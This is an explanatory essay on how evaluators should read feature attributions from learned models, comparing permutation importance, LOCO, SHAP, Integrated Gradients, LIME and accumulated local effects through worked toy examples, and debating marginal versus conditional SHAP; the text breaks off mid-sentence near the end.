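# How evaluators should interpret feature attributions from learned models

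## What feature attributions are and how they are computed

A feature attribution is a number, or sometimes a curve, that measures how much one input variable matters to a trained model. The input variables, such as a borrower's income, a patient's blood pressure, or a pixel in a photograph, are called predictors or features, and the quantity the model predicts is called the outcome. Some methods give each predictor one score for a whole dataset, usually the accuracy the model loses when someone scrambles or removes that predictor. Statisticians call this variable importance. Other methods divide a single prediction among the predictors, so two applicants for the same loan get different scores.

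People want these scores because the most accurate models are often hard to interpret. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has too many parameters for anyone to see at a glance how it uses a feature such as blood pressure. A list of scores is short enough for a journal article or an audit file. Many of its readers are evaluators, people who judge a model from outside its development, such as auditors, supervisors, courts and reviewers. They have to decide what follows from a score, which is harder than computing it because people use "important" to mean several different things.

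### One score, four claims

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a well-known bicycle hire dataset as its example. The dataset records the number of rentals on each of 731 days, along with 12 predictors such as temperature, humidity, season and day of the week. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, accounts for about 90% of the variation in rentals on test data. Temperature ranks among its six most important predictors. Readers could interpret that ranking in at least four ways.

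She could take it as a claim about the model, that the forest's predictions change, or get worse, when the temperature column changes. Anyone who can run the forest can check this claim, and it would still be true even if the forest predicted poorly.

A claim about the data is a statement that a predictor carries information about the outcome in the population. An example is the claim that knowing the temperature helps to forecast rentals, whatever model is used.

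A causal claim goes further because it means that changing the predictor in the world would change the outcome. An example is the claim that more people would have hired bicycles last Tuesday if it had been five degrees warmer.

A mechanistic claim describes the steps that produce an effect. The steps may happen in the world (warm air makes cycling pleasant, so commuters cycle instead of taking the bus) or inside the model (the trees first separate cold days from warm ones, then sort the warm days by humidity).

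Either of these claims can be true without the other. Temperature could predict rentals well without having much effect on them. Summer brings heat, for example, and it may also bring tourists who would hire bicycles in any weather. The time of year would then be a confounder, a variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome. Temperature can also affect rentals without improving the forecast. If warmth brings people outdoors and people outdoors hire bicycles, the number of people outdoors is a mediator, a variable through which temperature exerts its effect. Once that number is among the predictors, temperature may add no new information.

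*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separately defines several senses in which a predictor can be irrelevant. The model's formula may not depend on it, it may carry no information about the outcome (on its own, or beyond what the other predictors carry), the best model without it may be just as accurate, or intervening on it may leave the outcome unchanged. Some of these senses coincide under special conditions. In a randomised experiment, for instance, having no association with the outcome is equivalent to having no effect on it. Otherwise, an evaluator has to work out which sense a given score bears on, which requires knowing how the method computes it.

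### Scrambling a predictor, or leaving it out

A model with two predictors is small enough to work by hand:

f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2

The two predictors are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome always equals f. This gives four equally likely cases. The output is 0 when both predictors are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 3 when both are 1, so the average prediction is 1.25. The product term is an interaction, which here means that it adds 1 only when both predictors are 1.

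Permutation importance comes from Breiman, who in *Random Forests* (2001) needed a way to see inside a forest of a thousand trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the cases, so some cases are always left over to test it. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among the leftover cases, ran them down the tree, collected the trees' votes, and recorded how much the error rate rose. The same procedure works for any model. Measure the error, shuffle one column so that its values land on the wrong rows, measure the error again, and subtract. In symbols, as Ewald and colleagues write it:

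$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\big]$$

L is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions such as the squared error, and X₋ⱼ denotes all predictors other than j. X̃ is the shuffled predictor, which has the same distribution as the original but no connection to the outcome or the other predictors.

The small model's original error is zero. After x1 is shuffled, its value is unchanged half the time, and the prediction is still correct. The other half of the time, the prediction is off by 1 if x2 is 0 and by 2 if x2 is 1, so the squared error is 1 or 4, which averages 2.5. The average error over all cases is half of 2.5, so the permutation importance of x1 is 1.25.

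Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after scrambling a predictor by the original error, where others subtract the two. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the predictor doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the loss does not change. The ratio is undefined for the small model, whose original error is zero. The paper calls the ratio "model reliance" rather than "importance" to make clear that it measures how one particular model gets its accuracy.

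Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, which Ewald and colleagues credit to Lei and co-authors, also compares two errors, but it involves a second model. Delete the column, train again with the same learning procedure, and see how much worse the new model does:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j})\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\big]$$

The f with subscript −j is the retrained model. Without x1, the best any model can do in the example is predict the average outcome for each value of x2, which is 0.5 when x2 is 0 and 2 when x2 is 1. The first prediction always misses by 0.5 and the second by 1, so the squared errors are 0.25 and 1, and their average is 0.625.

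That is exactly half the permutation score. After a shuffle, the original model still relies on x1, so its predictions vary with a wrong value. The retrained model doesn't have x1, so it predicts the average over x1's possible values. With squared error, independent predictors and an ideal model, shuffling x1 always increases the error by twice as much as removing x1 and retraining.

With real data the gap can be far wider, because predictors overlap. In Breiman's example, which used medical records on diabetes, variable 2 had the highest permutation importance and variable 8 the second highest. A forest that used variable 2 alone misclassified 29.7% of test cases, against 23.1% for a forest with all the variables. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6, which ranked below variable 8, reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation was that variable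 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. The full forest uses both, so permuting either one raises its error, but variable 8 adds almost nothing to a forest that already has variable 2. The difference is milder in the bicycle data, where permutation importance and LOCO both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 in the top six, but in different orders.

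### Drawing the average prediction as a curve

Neither of those scores reveals whether rentals go up or down with temperature. A partial dependence plot does, at least for the model's predictions. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced it together with gradient boosting, a way to build accurate models out of many small trees. Pick a value z for the predictor, write z into every row of the data in place of the real value, and average the model's predictions. Then move on to the next value:

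$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z, X_{-j})\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(z, x_{i,-j})$$

The second form is the one that people compute, with N rows of data.

In the small model, setting x1 to 0 everywhere gives predictions of 0 and 1, depending on x2, with an average of 0.5. Setting x1 to 1 everywhere gives 1 and 3, with an average of 2. The partial dependence on x1 therefore rises by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. This rise is an average that matches no individual case, since switching x1 on adds 1 when x2 is 0 and 2 when x2 is 1. A partial dependence curve can be read causally under stated assumptions about what causes what, but calculating it involves only the model and a table of inputs.

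### Splitting a single prediction

A person whom a model has scored as high-risk usually wants to know about her own score, and a dataset-wide average doesn't help her much. The most popular way to divide one prediction among the model's input features uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Hart (2008) recounts in *Shapley Value* that Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to assess each player's prospects in a game with many players. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described it as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". If the players enter a room in random order, and each collects the amount by which her arrival raises the group's winnings, a player's Shapley value is the average of what she collects over all possible orders.

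To apply this to a model, treat the predictors as players and the prediction as the winnings. The formula for a model with d predictors is:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all predictors, and S ranges over every group of predictors that excludes j. The term in brackets is what j adds to the group. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random ordering of the predictors, the ones before j are exactly those in S.

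The value function, v, is the rule for what the model would predict when only some predictors are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined it as the model's average prediction among cases that share the known values, and named the resulting scores SHAP. One can instead hold the known values fixed, fill in the unknown ones from all cases, and average the predictions. The two versions agree when the predictors are independent, as the two coins are, but can differ otherwise. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace this use of Shapley values to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who split individual classifications by the same arithmetic.

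Take the case where x1 and x2 are both 1, so the prediction is 3.

1. With nothing known, the best summary of the model is its average, 1.25.
2. With x1 known to be 1, x2 is still a coin toss, so the average prediction is 2. The same holds with the roles reversed.
3. With both known, the prediction is 3.

If x1 is added first, it raises the value from 1.25 to 2, a contribution of 0.75. If it is added second, it raises the value from 2 to 3, a contribution of 1. Its attribution is the average, 0.875. By symmetry, x2 also gets 0.875, and the two attributions sum to 1.75, the full difference between 1.25 and 3.

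When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the prediction is 1, and the same steps give x1 a score of 0.625 and x2 a score of −0.875. So the same value of x1 can get different scores depending on x2. A predictor can also have a large score when its value is 0, because its average value is 0.5. Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over all cases to get a score for the whole dataset. For x1 that average is 0.75. This calculation doesn't use the true outcomes, whereas permutation importance and LOCO do.

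Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that express a prediction as a starting value plus one score per predictor, only the Shapley formula has three properties. The starting value and the scores add up to the prediction. A missing predictor gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that a predictor contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall. The result takes the value function as given, so it cannot be used to choose one.

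The formula requires v for every group of predictors, and 30 predictors form more than a billion groups. Lundberg and Lee showed that a suitably weighted linear regression yields the same scores. Their method, Kernel SHAP, runs this regression on a sample of the groups. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly. For a linear model with independent predictors, the SHAP value can be computed directly as the predictor's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

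### Following the slope

Neural networks allow another way to compute attributions, because software can calculate their gradients efficiently. The gradient of the output with respect to a predictor is the rate at which the output changes when that predictor changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the small model, the gradient with respect to x1 is 1 + x2. The gradient for each predictor is 2 at the case (1,1) and 1 at (0,0).

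Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pointed to a trap in this. Picture a model whose output climbs with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient method gives x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the slope along the whole way. Choose a baseline, which is a reference input that stands for absence, such as an all-black image. Walk in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, average the gradient over the walk, and multiply by the distance that the predictor travelled:

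$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Here x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral, which takes 20 to 300 runs of the network according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

From (0,0) to (1,1), both predictors equal α at every point of the walk. The gradient for x1 is therefore 1 + α, which averages 1.5, and x1 travels a distance of 1. So x1 gets 1.5 and x2 gets 1.5. The two add up to 3, the difference between the outputs at the two ends. Such adding up holds for Integrated Gradients in general, and its authors call the property completeness. (The walk passes through inputs such as (0.4, 0.4) that the coins never produce. The formula has a value there all the same, and the method uses it.)

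Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They then give new proofs of uniqueness under four different sets of conditions.

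LIME is the most direct of the common methods. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes it as a simple model that captures how the complex model behaves near a single case. LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the complex model on each, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the scores. For the case (1,1), the copies are the four combinations of 0 and 1. If all four have equal weight, the fitted coefficient of x1 is 1.5. If the most distant copy, (0,0), has almost no weight, the coefficient approaches 2. Any weighting that favours nearby copies gives a coefficient between those two values.

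### Why the numbers differ

All of these results describe one predictor in one model that makes no mistakes:

| Method | What it compares | Result for x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | squared error with x1 shuffled and with x1 intact | 1.25 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | squared error of the best model without x1 and of the full model | 0.625 |
| Partial dependence | average prediction with x1 set to 0 and to 1 | 0.5 and 2 |
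| SHAP at (1,1) | this prediction and the average prediction | 0.875 |
| Integrated Gradients at (1,1) | this prediction and the prediction at (0,0) | 1.5 |
| Gradient at (1,1) | this prediction and one a tiny step away | 2 |
| LIME at (1,1) | predictions for this case and for altered copies | 1.5 to 2 |

No row gives the one true importance of x1. The top two rows measure squared error and the others measure the prediction itself, so their units differ. Much of the disagreement among the others comes from the choice of baseline. SHAP gives 0.875 and Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 because their baselines differ, not because one comes from game theory and the other from calculus. If the Shapley calculation uses (0,0) as its baseline instead of the average over the data, x1 contributes 1 when added first and 2 when added second, which averages 1.5.

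The rule for sharing credit sometimes matters too. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two predictors, with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first predictor, which limits the output. The Shapley calculation gives half to each, because neither can raise the output on its own. They found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer, which seems right.

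The choice of method should start from the decision someone has to make. An engineer who worries that a sensor might start sending meaningless readings wants permutation importance, because the model will keep running on those readings. A doctor who wonders whether a blood test is worth its cost when all the other results are available wants LOCO. A borrower who asks why her score is above average wants something like SHAP. In the small model, the permutation importance is twice the LOCO value, and both are correct. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not swap these methods for one another, or rank them against one another, without knowing that they target the same notion of relevance.

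The small model also shows how the four kinds of claim differ, starting with claims about the model and claims about the data. If a developer trains a second model that ignores x1 and predicts 0.5 or 2 according to x2, then in that model x1 has zero permutation importance, SHAP values of zero and a flat partial dependence. These results are correct about the second model, but x1 still carries as much information about the outcome as it did before.

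To examine the causal claim, we can keep the original model but change how the data are generated. Suppose the outcome comes first, and x1 and x2 are symptoms of it. The outcome is 0 a quarter of the time, 3 a quarter of the time, and 1 otherwise. Both symptoms are absent when the outcome is 0 and present when it is 3. When it is 1, a fair coin flip determines which one appears. This process generates the same table of data as the two independent coins did, and the model and every number in the list above are also unchanged. But changing x1 now has no effect on the outcome, just as cooling a thermometer has no effect on a fever.

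The mechanistic claim can fail even more easily without changing the scores. The expression x1 + x2 + x1·x2 equals (1 + x1)·(1 + x2) − 1, so one program could add three terms while another multiplies two factors and subtracts 1. The two programs agree on every input, so all seven methods give them the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that any attribution method should give identical attributions to two networks that compute the same function, a condition they call implementation invariance.

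## The view that an attribution describes only the model

Calculating the scores in the last section required a fitted model, usually a table of inputs, and sometimes the true outcomes, but no knowledge of why people hire bicycles. The most cautious view of attributions therefore holds that a score summarises a function, as a mean summarises a dataset, and supports no further claim until someone shows which question it answers.

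Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue for this view in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. An ordinary statistic is a number or short list of numbers calculated from something much larger. They define a statistic of a function similarly, as a rule that takes a function, along with a probability distribution and a particular case if needed, and returns a few numbers. SHAP and LIME fit this definition, and so do a model's error rate, its gradient and the usual measures of fairness. Almost any calculation on a model would fit it, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a number explains anything.

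To explain a model, a statistic needs what Bordt and colleagues call an interpretation, which means that it formalises an ordinary idea and that the link between the idea and the formula is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this requirement because they give the smallest change to a case that would produce a different prediction, which answers "what would need to be different?" for that case.

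Proponents of this view argue that attribution methods cannot all be formalising the same ordinary idea of a feature being important to a prediction, because they often give very different answers about the same prediction. By contrast, mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several very different definitions of a computable function that all turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that the definitions had captured the idea.

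This argument is weaker than it seems. The mean and median of a set of incomes also differ, yet Bordt and colleagues cite them as statistics that people understand well. Disagreement between methods shows that "important" is too vague, but each method could still measure something more specific. Permutation importance, for example, measures how much worse this model would do if the values in one column were randomly shuffled.

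Their comparison with the p-value is more persuasive. A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. People often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Even trained scientists make this mistake, although universities teach the correct definition. Attributions have more complicated definitions, and people agree less about what they mean, so we should expect more mistakes. Bordt and colleagues list several from the literature, such as the belief that a zero score for a protected characteristic shows that a model is fair.

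Defenders of SHAP could cite Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, but the theorem takes the value function as given, and researchers have argued for years about which value function to use. The theorem seems to use a method that Bordt and colleagues accept for justifying an interpretation, which is to list the properties any formula should have and show that only one formula has them.

### Two ways to leave a predictor out

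Lundberg and Lee's definition, which averages over cases that share the known values, is the conditional value function. The alternative, which fills in the unknown values from all cases, is the marginal value function:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

S is the set of known predictors and S̄ is the set of unknown ones.

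The model f = 2·x1 receives a second predictor, x2, but does not use it. Both predictors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When x1 and x2 are both 1, the prediction is 2.

| What is known | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 = 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only when x2 alone is known. The marginal calculation then draws x1 from all cases, where it averages 0. The conditional calculation uses only cases with x2 = 1, where x1 averages 0.8, so the model's average prediction is 1.6.

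In the marginal column, x1 adds 2 whether it comes first or second, and x2 adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 2 and 0. In the conditional column, x1 adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, which averages 1.2. x2 adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 0.8, so it gets 40% of the credit even though the model ignores it.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives a general formula for linear models with two correlated predictors. For the case (1, −1), the formula gives x2 a score of −0.8 and x1 a score of 2.8, which is more than the whole prediction.

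Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the conditional version is a mistake. They distinguish a person's true feature from the input the program receives. A patient's real blood pressure has causes and effects throughout her body, and it varies with her age and weight. The number in the blood pressure field affects only the program's output. An evaluator can find out what that number does by overwriting it and leaving the other fields alone. Typing a new number doesn't change anyone's weight, so the other fields keep their usual distribution, and the output averaged over that distribution is exactly the marginal value. The only causal fact the argument needs is that a program's inputs cause its output, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

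Lundberg and Lee approximated their own definition with the marginal version because it was easier to compute. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the marginal version should have been the definition.

Their experiment adds little to this argument. They took smartphone sensor data with 561 features, repeatedly picked four features at random, and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. They then compared both kinds of SHAP value with a "true" attribution, each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Marginal SHAP came closer, but this was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model marginal SHAP is that formula.

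Rozenfeld also objects that conditional SHAP averages two incompatible causal accounts. If x1 causes x2, x1 should get the full 2. If x2 causes x1, x2 should get 1.6 and x1 the remaining 0.4. The averages are 1.2 for x1 and 0.8 for x2, as above. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version confuses correlation with causation and that nobody should use it when features are correlated. That conclusion seems too strong. The objection is fair against anyone who thinks that x2 has an effect of 0.8 on the model's output, but 1.6 is the right answer to a different question, which is what output to expect from the model on learning only that x2 is 1.

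Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the marginal version is true to the model, the conditional version is true to the data, and the choice between them depends on the application. To demonstrate this, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and reset up to ten of them, one by one, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking can include features that the model ignores, and resetting those doesn't change the prediction.

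They also tested a case where the model is only a means of learning about something else. Using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response by summing the measurements for 40 of 1,000 genes and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few predictors from each correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP did, because it gave credit to useful genes that the lasso had dropped. However, marginal SHAP did about as well once they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated predictors. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data may do better to change the model than the attribution method.

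The two versions can give an evaluator opposite impressions. Chen and colleagues trained a model without body mass index to predict death within five years, using health survey data from 25,535 people. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index a nonzero score, because it correlates with features the model uses. If the omitted feature were a protected characteristic, that score would wrongly suggest that the model uses it, though it could be a useful warning that other features act as proxies.

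Researchers still haven't settled the matter. According to its documentation, the community edition of the SHAP software uses the marginal version by default for linear models. *shapr* (2025), which describes a rival package, warns that marginal values mislead when features depend strongly on one another, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. If an audit file reports "SHAP values" without specifying the version, evaluators can't tell from a high score whether the model uses the predictor at all.

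### Inputs that never occur

The warning in *shapr* is about a real problem with the marginal version. Overwriting one field and leaving the others alone can create records of people who don't exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Scrambling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Partial dependence plots have the same problem.

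Even in the small example, the marginal calculation often gives the model unlikely inputs. When x1 is 1, x2 lies between about −0.4 and 2 in 95% of real cases, but more than a third of the values that the calculation fills in for x2 fall outside that range. This does no harm with f = 2·x1, because that formula behaves the same way everywhere, but most machine learning models are less regular.

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten predictors plus a little noise, so they knew the right ranking. The first five predictors, x1 to x5, all had a weight of 1. When the predictors were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When the correlation between x1 and x2 was set to 0.9, those two ranked above x3, x4 and x5 for the forests and the networks, and often above a predictor with a weight of 1.2.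 The ranking stayed correct for the linear models.

The reason is easiest to see with a decision tree, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of the training cases that fall in the same box as the new case. If large values of x1 always come with large values of x2, no training cases have large x1 and small x2. Any box that covers this empty corner must also extend to some data, which may have small values of x1. Suppose that only x1 affects the outcome. Shuffling x2 moves some cases into the empty corner, where the tree may give them the prediction for a small x1. The error then rises, and x2 looks important.

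Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found a more extreme example in a well-known dataset of Boston house values, which average about 22.5. Their linear regression included products of pairs of predictors and explained about 92% of the variation in test data. For a house worth 8.8, it predicted 6.0, but the SHAP value for the property tax rate was 448. To calculate that score, the software ran the model on combinations of features for which it predicted −1000.

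How much unrestricted shuffling distorts importance scores depends on the model. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations, the scores for a random forest on the same data changed little. For a neural network, the top two predictors stayed the same, but the score for access to highways had been about 300% too high.

A strict defender of the marginal version can accept all of this. The regression does predict −1000 for that imaginary house, so 448 is a fact about the function. But it depends on the function's output for inputs that no real house will have. Suppose, as in an example from Janzing and colleagues, that two predictors, x1 and x2, are always equal. A model that returns x1 and a model that returns x2 will agree on every case that can occur. Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second, while conditional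 SHAP splits it evenly in both.

This can happen with realistic models too. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) compares a linear formula and a decision tree that fit the same bent line. The two get different marginal scores because they behave differently on impossible inputs. So the claim that an attribution describes only the model is ambiguous, because "the model" could mean the whole formula or only its behavior on inputs that could actually occur.

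### Moving in small steps

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a way around the dilemma, the accumulated local effects plot. Like a partial dependence plot, it draws a curve for one predictor, but it moves each case only a short distance:

1. Cut the predictor's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of cases.
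2. For each case in an interval, predict once with the predictor at the interval's upper edge and once at its lower edge. Leave the case's other values as they are, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, then shift the whole curve so that it averages zero.

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in I_k}\big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big] - c$$

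Here I_k is the set of n_k cases in interval k, which runs from z_{k−1} to z_k. The interval that contains x is k(x), and c is the shift.

For f = 2·x1, the curve for x1 rises by 2 per unit and the curve for x2 is flat, however strongly x1 and x2 are correlated. Averaging the predictions of real cases near each value of x2 would also avoid impossible inputs, but it would give x2 a slope of 1.6. The subtraction in step 2 prevents this false slope because x1 has the same value in both predictions and cancels out.

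Apley tested accumulated local effects on 200 cases scattered closely around the line x1 = x2, with the outcome x1 + x2². The partial dependence plot of a decision tree fitted to these cases was far too high for small values of x1, while the accumulated local effects curve stayed close to the true straight line. A partial dependence curve with 50 points also needs 25 times as many predictions as an accumulated local effects curve.

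Accumulated local effects plots have trouble with interactions. If the model is x1·x2 and the predictors have correlation ρ, the curve for x1 is the parabola ρ(x1² − 1)/2, while the partial dependence plot is flat. Apley argues that neither curve means much alone, and that one should look at the two predictors together.

Reducing the curve to a single importance score again raises the question of what the score should measure. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, want a predictor's importance in an additive model to depend only on its own contribution, regardless of what it correlates with. By that standard, x1 and x3 in Hooker and Mentch's simulation are equally important, since they have equal weights and equal spread. Borgonovo and colleagues reuse the simulation but define importance as the information a predictor carries beyond all the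 others. With a correlation of 0.9, they give the true importance of x1 as 0.033 and that of x3 as 0.176. A method that ranks the two equally is therefore right by one standard and wrong by the other. The right answer depends on the question even when the formula and data are known, which supports Bordt and colleagues' main point better than the disagreement between methods does.

### What an evaluator can conclude

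An evaluator who accepts this view can still conclude that a model's formula depends on a predictor if the predictor's marginal SHAP value is exact and nonzero. If postcode has such a value, a lender is wrong to claim that its model ignores postcodes. A nonzero conditional SHAP value doesn't prove that the formula depends on the predictor, as the body mass index example showed.

A zero proves much less, even in the marginal version. For f = 2·x1 and the case (0,1), x1 scores zero because 0 is its average value, although x1 is the only feature the model uses. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise auditors to measure the property they care about directly when a measure exists. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model is fair should calculate a fairness measure.

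The main reply to this view is that evaluators usually care about the world as well as the function. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, separates explaining a machine from explaining the real world, and argues that explanations of a machine are meaningful only when they are causal. Suppose that x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model returns x2. If x1 does not affect x2 in the world, x1 has no importance. If x2 is instead the product of x1 and a hidden third sign, changing x1 changes x2 and therefore the model's output, even though the function is the same.

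If a loan model uses an applicant's income and ignores her job, marginal SHAP will give her job a score of zero, which correctly describes the function. If she loses the job, her income will fall and so will her chance of a loan. Bordt and colleagues could fairly answer that the effect of losing her job is a different question and needs a different statistic. But it is probably the question she had in mind, and a lender who replied with the attribution would be telling her that her job doesn't matter.

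## The view that attributions reveal associations in the data

Scientists who train a random forest on, say, bicycle rentals usually want to learn about cyclists rather than the forest. Many statisticians think they can, because a model that predicts new cases well can stand in for the population its data came from. On this view, the right importance measure shows which predictors carry information about the outcome, regardless of which model they trained.

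Freiesleben and colleagues make a philosophical case for this view in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022). In a traditional scientific model, each part represents something in the world. For example, a regression coefficient might represent the rise in blood pressure per year of age. The weights of a neural network don't correspond to anything so definite. According to the summary in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the network as a whole can still represent the phenomenon, and that scientists can use interpretation methods to extract particular properties of the phenomenon from it.

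With squared error, the best possible prediction for a case is the average outcome among everyone in the population with the same predictor values. That average doesn't depend on any algorithm, so a forest and a neural network that both come close to it must also come close to each other, at least for cases that actually occur.

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, go further and define importance without mentioning a particular model. In the notation of *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026), which restates the definition, it is:

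$$\psi_j = V(f_0, P_0) - V(f_{0,-j}, P_0)$$

P₀ is the population, and V is a measure of accuracy, such as the share of the outcome's variance that a prediction rule explains. f₀ is the most accurate rule, and f₀,₋ⱼ is the most accurate rule that ignores predictor j. LOCO scores from real models estimate the difference in accuracy between these two rules.

### Alone, or given the other predictors

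"Carries information" can mean two things. A predictor is associated with the outcome alone if knowing it changes the probabilities of the outcome. It is associated given the other predictors if it still changes those probabilities for someone who already knows all the others:

$$\text{alone: } P(Y\mid X_j)\neq P(Y) \qquad\quad \text{given the others: } P(Y\mid X_j, X_{-j})\neq P(Y\mid X_{-j})$$

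Whether a feature helps predict the outcome by itself doesn't determine whether it helps once the other features are known. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent fair coins, and the outcome is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match (exclusive or, XOR). Knowing only x1 leaves the outcome at fifty-fifty, but knowing both x1 and x2 determines it. Conversely, if the outcome equals x1 and x2 is a noisy copy of x1, then x2 helps predict the outcome by itself but adds nothing once x1 is known.

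The doctor mentioned earlier, who wondered whether a blood test was worth its cost, was asking whether the test is associated with the disease given the other features. Ewald and colleagues point out that she might instead ask which blood markers are associated with the disease on their own, or whether two cheap markers can replace an expensive one, which concerns association given a chosen group of features.

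### What each measure detects

Two measures need introducing here. Conditional permutation importance shuffles a predictor in a way that preserves its relationship with the other predictors. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to a model's accuracy instead of to one prediction, and the version considered here uses the conditional value function. Ewald and colleagues worked out what can be inferred from each measure:

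| Measure | Kind of association | A non-zero score proves it if | A zero score rules it out if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | alone | the predictor is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome | the model gives the true probabilities, and the predictor is independent of the others both overall and among cases with the same outcome |
| Accuracy of a model with only this predictor | alone | that model is the best possible | that model gives the true probabilities |
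| Conditional permutation importance | given all the others | the shuffling is done correctly | the model gives the true probabilities |
| LOCO | given all the others | both models are the best possible | both models give the true probabilities |
| SAGE | given some group of the others, or alone | the model is the best possible | the model gives the true probabilities |

The last column assumes that the analyst measures error with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Squared error can miss some associations. If a predictor makes the outcome more variable without changing its average, the best prediction under squared error ignores that predictor, so LOCO and both kinds of permutation importance are zero. An insurer who cares about extreme losses would still want to know about it.

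Conditional permutation importance has the most undemanding condition for a non-zero score. If a predictor adds nothing to the others, then replacing its value with one from another case that has the same values for the other predictors produces data that look just like the original. The error can't change, however bad the model is. In practice, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, do this in four steps:

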